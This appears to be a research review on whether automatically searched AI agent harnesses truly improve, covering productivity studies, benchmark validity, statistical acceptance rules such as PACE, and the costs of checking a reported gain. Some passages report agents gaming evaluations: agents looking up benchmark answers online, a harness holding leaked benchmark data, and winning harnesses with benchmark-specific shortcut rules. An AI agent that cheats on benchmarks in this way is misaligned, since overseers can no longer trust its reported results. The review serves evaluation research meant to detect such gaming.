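In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

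Some of that increase might have happened without AI. The main estimate compares each developer before and after starting to use AI and removes changes that affected the whole company in the same month. By this estimate, AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

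The added code also made more work for reviewers. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company did not have to undo changes more often. The typical pull request also grew larger, which suggests that developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target. He and colleagues stress that these results do not show how valuable the added code is.

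Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could be zero. This fits the idea that agents struggle with large existing codebases, though the newer repositories also use more modern technology.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Using every type of tool, up to autonomous agents, raised commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and software releases by only 30%. More new apps appeared in four app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps did not increase.

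Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains at each later stage. Their model combines code and human effort with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. As a simplified example, suppose there is one stage in which both have equal weight, human effort stays the same and the amount of code is multiplied by $x$. Output is then multiplied by

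$$y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Output rises by 24% with 2.8 times as much code, and would rise by only 26% with unlimited code. An agent could therefore be as good at writing code as its score suggests and still add little to what a company releases. The study's weak point is that its only evidence of quality is how people use the apps. It also does not cover software that companies write for their own use.

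### Do better-scoring models do more useful work?

Higher benchmark scores do tend to go with better real-world performance, at least when the differences in score are large. METR found that newer models scored higher on tests and that maintainers accepted more of their work. Acceptance seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference was not significant at the 5% level and shrank when METR included only the leading models. METR says explicitly that it is not advising against using benchmarks to compare models.

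Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, even though the tasks are too self-contained to imply that agents could replace a whole profession. Demirer et al. found that effects grew with each generation of tools and followed the timing of major model launches. He et al. could not confirm a link with model launches at their company. In their test, a made-up launch date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real launch dates.

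A more direct test is whether users prefer an agent in the kinds of work where its scores improved most. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared changes in users' ratings with changes in benchmark scores across several categories of software work. The correlation was 0.66 for the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet, but −0.11 for the comparison of Claude 4 Sonnet with GPT-5. The analysis is exploratory and covers too few categories to give a precise correlation, but the second result suggests that an improvement in score may not always mean an improvement for users.

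Most of this support comes from comparing models, often across a year or more of progress. It is weak evidence of how two harnesses compare when they run on the same model, as is the stable ranking after Terminal-Bench was repaired.

### Has anyone tested a searched harness on real users?

There seems to be no published field trial comparing a harness found by automated search with the one the search started from, and no study comparing how such harnesses rank on benchmarks with how they rank in real use. Google tested AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule in its data centres, but that rule is an ordinary program, not an agent.

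The closest trial took place at Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping service where computer-generated presenters answer viewers' questions. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), by the service's language model team, describes a process for improving the presenters' harness. An AI system groups failures, diagnoses them and proposes edits. A developer then approves the plan, runs the evaluation and decides whether to keep the edits.

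On 482 development examples, the first round raised accuracy from 82.4% to 92.1%. The second raised it to 92.6% and also made the replies more effective. Two more rounds made one or both measures worse, so the team kept the second version. In a trial with real viewers, the new system increased product page views per participating user by 0.91% compared with a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools.

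That result shows the complete system did slightly better on one commercial measure. It doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because people approved the edits, the team had also trained a small model to work with changing harnesses, and the control was a different kind of agent. More page views also may not mean better answers.

Another deployed agent, which answers questions about sports data, went through 30 harness versions based on failures in use. *Sports Agent* (2026) reports that scores trended upward with several setbacks, and the last version scored within half a point of the best. But the scores come from one fixed test set, not from users.

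*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares changes in offline test scores with changes in users' behaviour in live experiments. It covers a related product, the models that suggest code edits as a programmer types. One offline score had a negative rank correlation with how many suggestions users dismissed, but the 95% interval ran from −0.95 to −0.09 in one phase of development and from −0.92 to +0.34 in another. Another association changed sign between the two phases. GitHub's developers treat the results as hypotheses about particular outcomes, not as proof that offline scores can rank models by how they will perform with users.

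## What evidence separates a design that generalises from a lucky one?

A higher score has several possible explanations, and no single test can rule out all of them. The table lists each test with the explanation it addresses.

| Test | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run the winner and the starting harness on the same tasks | Luck in the winning score | Fitting to those tasks, shortcuts, extra computation | Agent runs, but no new tasks |
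| Run both once the search is over on a sealed set of tasks | Fitting to the search tasks | Shortcuts that work across the benchmark, extra computation | Tasks that the search cannot use |
| Repeat the whole search | One lucky search | Anything that every repeat would exploit | The full price of a search, each time |
| Give the starting harness equal computation | More attempts per task | Luck, fitting, shortcuts | As many tokens as the new harness uses |
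| Switch off suspect rules and repair the grading | Known shortcuts | Shortcuts that nobody noticed | Expert time to read code and graders, then new runs |
| Test on other benchmarks and models | A narrow design | Differences between benchmarks and real work | Setting up each benchmark, and runs for each model |
| Blind expert review or a field trial | Good scores but poor work | Whether other users would see the same result | Experts' hours, or weeks of use |

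### Matching the test to the claim

A company that wants to adopt a particular harness doesn't have to repeat the search that found it. Zeng and colleagues point out that only evaluation noise limits how precisely one can measure a fixed harness's gain on a benchmark. Someone who claims that one search method beats another must also account for variance between runs of the search.

Repeating a search takes many agent runs. A search that tests 20 candidates once on each of 89 tasks takes 1,780 runs, so five such searches take 8,900. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reduces the number of runs by testing each candidate on a changing subset of tasks, chosen mainly from those whose earlier results varied most.

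A sealed set is useful only if nobody uses it to choose between candidates. *StarHarness* (2026) therefore uses a separate group of hidden tasks for that choice and keeps the sealed set for the final test.

Researchers disagree about what the matched baseline should include. *VERSE* (2026) compares four search systems with the same model, budget and selection rule, but excludes test-time scaling because it adapts to each task and leaves no reusable harness. That objection applies to methods that need test results for every new task, but not to a starting harness that makes two attempts and has a model choose between them, since anyone can reuse that design.

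*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares the starting and optimised harnesses by their chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. If the optimised harness does better with one attempt but not with many, it mainly makes the agent more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes solve. That still helps a user who has only one attempt.

Expert review needs a large sample too. If maintainers accept 30% of the old harness's changes, they would need to review about 350 changes from each harness to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% with the new one.

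### Rules for accepting a change

All of these tests can be run after the search ends, but a search that improves one current harness also needs a rule for accepting changes as it runs. The usual rule, greedy acceptance, keeps any change that scores higher, whether by one task or ten. In the earlier example, a change that made the harness 4.5 points worse had a 16% chance of being accepted. A search that tried 100 such changes, with new noise each time, would accept about 16 of them.

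One alternative is to require a larger lead. Hu and Tang give the threshold that maximises the expected improvement from a single round. Let $\mu$ be the average true effect of a proposed change, $s$ the standard deviation of those effects and $e$ the noise in a measured gain. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the search should accept the best candidate only when its measured gain exceeds

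$$\tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

If changes make the harness 3 points worse on average, with $s = 2$ and $e = 4.5$, the threshold is about 15 points. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is correct only if changes have no effect on average. Neither $\mu$ nor $s$ is directly observable during a search, so Hu and Tang estimated them from pilot runs in which every candidate also answered a large set of extra questions. Their version of the rule, the pilot-calibrated gate, also allows for errors that candidates share.

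They also tested two simpler rules. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new version is no better than the old one, it should get at most half of these right. With 16 questions and a 5% significance level, a change must fix at least five wrong answers if it breaks no right ones, and at least seven if it breaks one. The smallest lead that can pass is therefore five questions, or 31 percentage points.

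The other rule, select-then-confirm, chooses the best candidate on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half. At least in the first round, the choice of candidate doesn't depend on the second half, but each decision uses half as many questions.

### How PACE can check after every task

An ordinary significance test assumes that the number of tasks was fixed in advance. A program that checks after every task and stops at the first significant result will produce too many false alarms. *PACE* (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation; ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces the ordinary test with one that permits repeated checks.

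PACE runs the current and new versions on the same tasks and ignores those where both pass or both fail. It treats each remaining task as a bet on the new version, starting with an imaginary stake of 1. If $w = 1$ when the new version wins and $w = 0$ when it loses, the stake $E$ changes to

$$E \times \big(1+\lambda(2w-1)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of the stake placed on each bet. With the published setting of $\lambda = 0.5$, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the change when the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. Eight straight wins are enough, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. After one loss, it takes ten wins in total.

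If the new version is no better than the old one and wins half of the disagreements, the average multiplier is $(1.5+0.5)/2 = 1$, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1 in a fair game and never goes below zero has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds no matter when the game stops, so PACE can check after each task.

The guarantee applies to one fixed candidate, so a search that tests 100 useless changes may still accept up to five on average. Hu and Tang add that choosing the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing the same tasks in later rounds, removes even this guarantee. ZayxShawn treats the effect of reusing tasks as an empirical question.

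### What stricter acceptance gains and misses

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts. Decisions to accept or reject a change were based on 40 school mathematics problems, and another 120 problems were used to check whether each accepted change had helped. An acceptance counted as false if the change did not improve accuracy on those 120 problems.

In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it gave a large real improvement. Across five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, greedy acceptance kept 3.4 changes on average, and 42% of them were false improvements. PACE kept only the real improvement, and both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much between runs that the difference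 may be due to chance.

In another experiment, the models answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of them false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, but the largest lost nothing even though every accepted change was false. PACE made less than one change per run. A paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring stronger evidence rather than from the betting method.

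The price is missed improvement. When ZayxShawn made the harmful instruction milder, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE 14. The loss can be much greater for small improvements, because the stake grows over time only if the new version wins more than

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3} \approx 63\%$$

of the disagreements. Suppose a new harness is truly 3.4 points better, the median margin in published comparisons, and the two harnesses disagree on 20% of tasks. The new one then wins only 58.5% of the disagreements. At the published setting, PACE would reject it at least 65% of the time, however many tasks were available. A smaller bet would help, but the stake would then need more tasks to reach 20.

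Hu and Tang found no overall advantage for stricter rules in their pre-registered runs. With 16 questions, the pilot-calibrated gate finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on held-out questions and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, though neither average difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test did clearly worse on the question-sorting task, finishing 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger one.

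Hu and Tang's models began with a one-sentence instruction, and the first rewrite often brought a large real gain that a strict rule could reject. ZayxShawn's second experiment offered no such gain, so a strict rule could do little harm. A strict rule therefore makes most sense late in a search, once the obvious defects are gone. The pilot-calibrated gate already allows for this by estimating $\mu$ and $s$ separately for the first round and for later ones, but it did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. Both studies edited instructions rather than complete agents.

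A search can also keep greedy acceptance but measure its progress on separate questions. Hu and Tang tested the first and latest instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the search's budget for testing candidates, and removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, still too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

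### Testing the proposer and selector separately

Zeng and colleagues recommend testing a search's proposer, which writes candidates, separately from its selector, which picks among them. To test the proposer, researchers run a pool of its candidates many times and estimate the quality of the best among $K$ of them. To test the selector, they give it $K$ candidates from a fixed pool and measure the true quality of the one it picks.

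In the selector test on Terminal-Bench, increasing the number of candidates, $K$, from one to 100 barely improved any practical selector's choice. A perfect selector achieved more with fewer than five candidates than any practical selector did with all 100, so writing more candidates would have been wasted effort. Building a pool of candidates takes thousands of agent runs, but researchers can then test new selectors on the stored results.

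Zeng and colleagues recommend checking an agent's behaviour, such as whether it runs a test after editing a file and whether its test commands leave error messages visible. In a preliminary analysis, the check for visible error messages had 13 to 57 times less evaluation noise than pass-or-fail results. But a search that selected only on such checks could produce an agent that runs pointless tests after every edit.

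*Towards Direct Evaluation of Harness Optimizers via Priority Ranking* (2026) tests a proposer without running a search. The proposer receives a harness and its history, then ranks four parts of the harness (prompt, tools, memory and workflow) by how much updating each would help. To find the correct ranking, the researchers had three coding agents each rewrite every part separately, then measured how the success rate of the agent using the harness changed. They kept 182 cases in which the three rankings agreed reasonably well.

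Ranking took about an hour and $64, compared with 18 hours and $524 for complete searches. The correlation between a proposer choosing the right part and improving an agent was 0.602, but with only 12 proposers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.87. Even the best proposer chose the right part only 30.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The correct rankings are also uncertain, because neighbouring parts had to differ by only half a percentage point in success rate, well below the usual noise in agent tests. Three random rankings of four parts would meet the agreement requirement about one time in five. The ranking test could help a team decide which proposers to try first, but not whether to adopt a harness.

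In the same study, people examined 150 harnesses from real searches and judged nearly half of the updates harmful, based on reading the changes rather than on measured losses. When the proposers predicted whether an update would help, the best was right 55% of the time.

### Benchmarks for the search itself

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) measured how well nine language models could improve another agent's harness. The agent's model stayed fixed, and its starting harness could only run shell commands and submit an answer. Each of the nine models had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve the harness, with access to results on 160 tasks. The final harness then ran on 448 different tasks from the same five benchmarks, which covered web search, office work and general agent work.

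All nine proposers improved the held-out score, by 6.2 to 16.6 points. The best harness, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, raised it from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 of a set of hand-built harnesses. About 13 of those 16.6 points came from web search, using tools that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote because the starting harness had none. This improvement carried over to new tasks, but a human engineer would probably have made it first.

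Huang and colleagues ran every experiment only once, so their claims about smaller differences are weaker. They report that two proposers beat the hand-built harness on general tasks, but the scores correspond to 38 and 36 successes out of 64. They also favoured tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, which makes the benchmark more sensitive to harness changes but probably makes gains look larger than they would on ordinary tasks.

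An overall score can also rise while performance on one type of task falls sharply. In one search with GLM-5.2 as the agent's model, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7 while success on general tasks fell from 73.4% to 46.9%. A company that needed the agent mostly for general tasks would have been better off with the starting harness.

*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) follows a harness throughout the search. It uses separate tasks to update the harness, track its progress, test it on similar work and test it on different subjects. It also replays the training tasks to check whether the agent can still solve those it solved before.

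Agentic Harness Engineering and TF-GRPO, a method that learns from groups of attempts, each solved six more of the 35 validation tasks. On 55 new tasks from the same sources, Agentic Harness Engineering solved five more and TF-GRPO solved two more. On 80 questions from other subjects, Agentic Harness Engineering solved five more and TF-GRPO solved two fewer. Methods with equal validation gains can therefore perform differently on other tasks, although these differences are small enough to be chance.

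The replays revealed a temporary failure that a test of the final harness would have missed. With Agentic Harness Engineering, the agent solved 34 of 80 training tasks at the start, six after the fourth of five rounds, and 43 at the end. An edit had broken the code that builds messages to the model, and the last round repaired it. In another search, which used only exam questions, the final harness solved no validation or test tasks, although an earlier version had done better than the original. Keeping old versions and checking each new one on a few familiar tasks would guard against such failures.

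### A common record of every run

Results from different teams are hard to compare if each team uses its own evaluation software. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, by Kapoor and colleagues, gives all agents the same interface, a Python function that accepts a task and returns a response. The same software can then run an agent on a local computer, in an isolated container or on hundreds of virtual machines. Each benchmark supplies its tasks and scoring method in a common format.

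For every task, the software records the model calls, token use, cost and full trace. The leaderboard shows accuracy against cost, so a reader can see when a slightly better score needs far more computation. On one science benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini 27%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

An agent's logs can reveal problems that its score does not show. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online. Kapoor and colleagues excluded the results of a harness for airline customer service after log analysis showed that it contained leaked benchmark data. They also found that some providers change the model behind an unchanged name without notice. A team that compares an old score with a new one may therefore be comparing two models, so it should run both harnesses during the same period.

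These records make a comparison easier to check, but they don't provide held-out tasks or correct a winning score for the bias that comes from picking the highest one. The evaluation was also fairly expensive, at about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each on average.

### Whether to adopt a harness that went from 60% to 69%

Suppose a search tests 20 candidates once each on the same 89 tasks. The starting harness solves 53 tasks (60%). The winner solves 61 (69%) and uses twice as many tokens per task.

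Terminal-Bench scores typically have 4 points of noise on 53 tasks, which corresponds to about 3.1 points on 89 tasks. If all 20 candidates were exactly as good as the starting harness, the highest-scoring one would still beat it by 5.8 points on average, and by at least 9.0 points in about 18% of searches. The reported lead is therefore weak evidence by itself.

To calculate what further tests must show, let $v$ be the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of solving a task in one attempt. The noise above implies $v \approx 0.085$. Let $w$ be the standard deviation of the true gain across tasks, and suppose it is 0.15, or 15 points. If both harnesses run $r$ times on each of $n$ new tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is

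$$\sqrt{\frac{2v/r+w^2}{n}}$$

Re-runs on the original tasks measure the gain only on those tasks, so the $w^2$ term disappears. In the table, the required lead is 1.96 standard errors, which puts the lower end of the 95% interval just above zero.

| Comparison | Agent attempts | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
| Winner and starting harness, original 89 tasks, 8 runs each | 1,424 | 3.0 points |
| Winner and starting harness, 34 held-out tasks, 8 runs each | 544 | 7.0 points |
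| Winner and starting harness, 300 new tasks, 3 runs each | 1,800 | 3.2 points |
| Winner and two attempts with the starting harness, same 300 tasks, 3 runs each | 1,800 more | About 3.2 points |

The team should leave the original scores out of the re-run's averages, because the search chose the winner for its high score. If the new averages are 60.5% and 66.0%, the lead of 5.5 points passes the test but is 3.5 points smaller than the reported gain.

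The search has already used all 89 tasks, so to set aside 34 of them the team would have to repeat the search on the other 55. Even then, a harness with a true gain of 5.5 points would reach the required 7.0 only about a third of the time. With 300 new tasks, perhaps recent requests from the company's own engineers, the same harness would pass about 92% of the time. Luck in the original score doesn't affect the result on new tasks, so a team with enough of them could skip the re-run.

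Suppose the new tasks give 58.0% for the starting harness and 63.0% for the winner. The lead of 5.0 points passes, but the winner used twice the computation. The fair comparison is with two attempts by the starting harness. If exactly one attempt succeeds and a model picks the right one with probability $c$, the baseline's success rate is

$$\bar p+(2c-1)v$$

where $\bar p$ is the starting harness's average success rate in one attempt. This assumes independent attempts and the same $v$ on the new tasks. The result depends heavily on how well the model chooses:

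| Chance of picking the right attempt | Starting harness with two attempts | Winner's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 58.0% | 5.0 points |
| 60% | 59.7% | 3.3 points |
| 75% | 62.3% | 0.8 points |
| 100% (reliable tests) | 66.5% | −3.5 points |

The winner clears the required 3.2 points only if the model picks the right attempt at most about 61% of the time. The team should measure that rate. All three tests would take 5,024 attempts, nearly three times as many as the search took, and cost about $9,200 at the leaderboard's average price.

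Before spending that money, the team should read the winner's code and switch off any rule that refers to the benchmark. If the matched baseline then comes within a point of the winner, the team has no good reason to maintain a more complicated harness. If the winner leads by more than 3.2 points, the team should next run a limited trial in which engineers review both harnesses' work without knowing which produced it.
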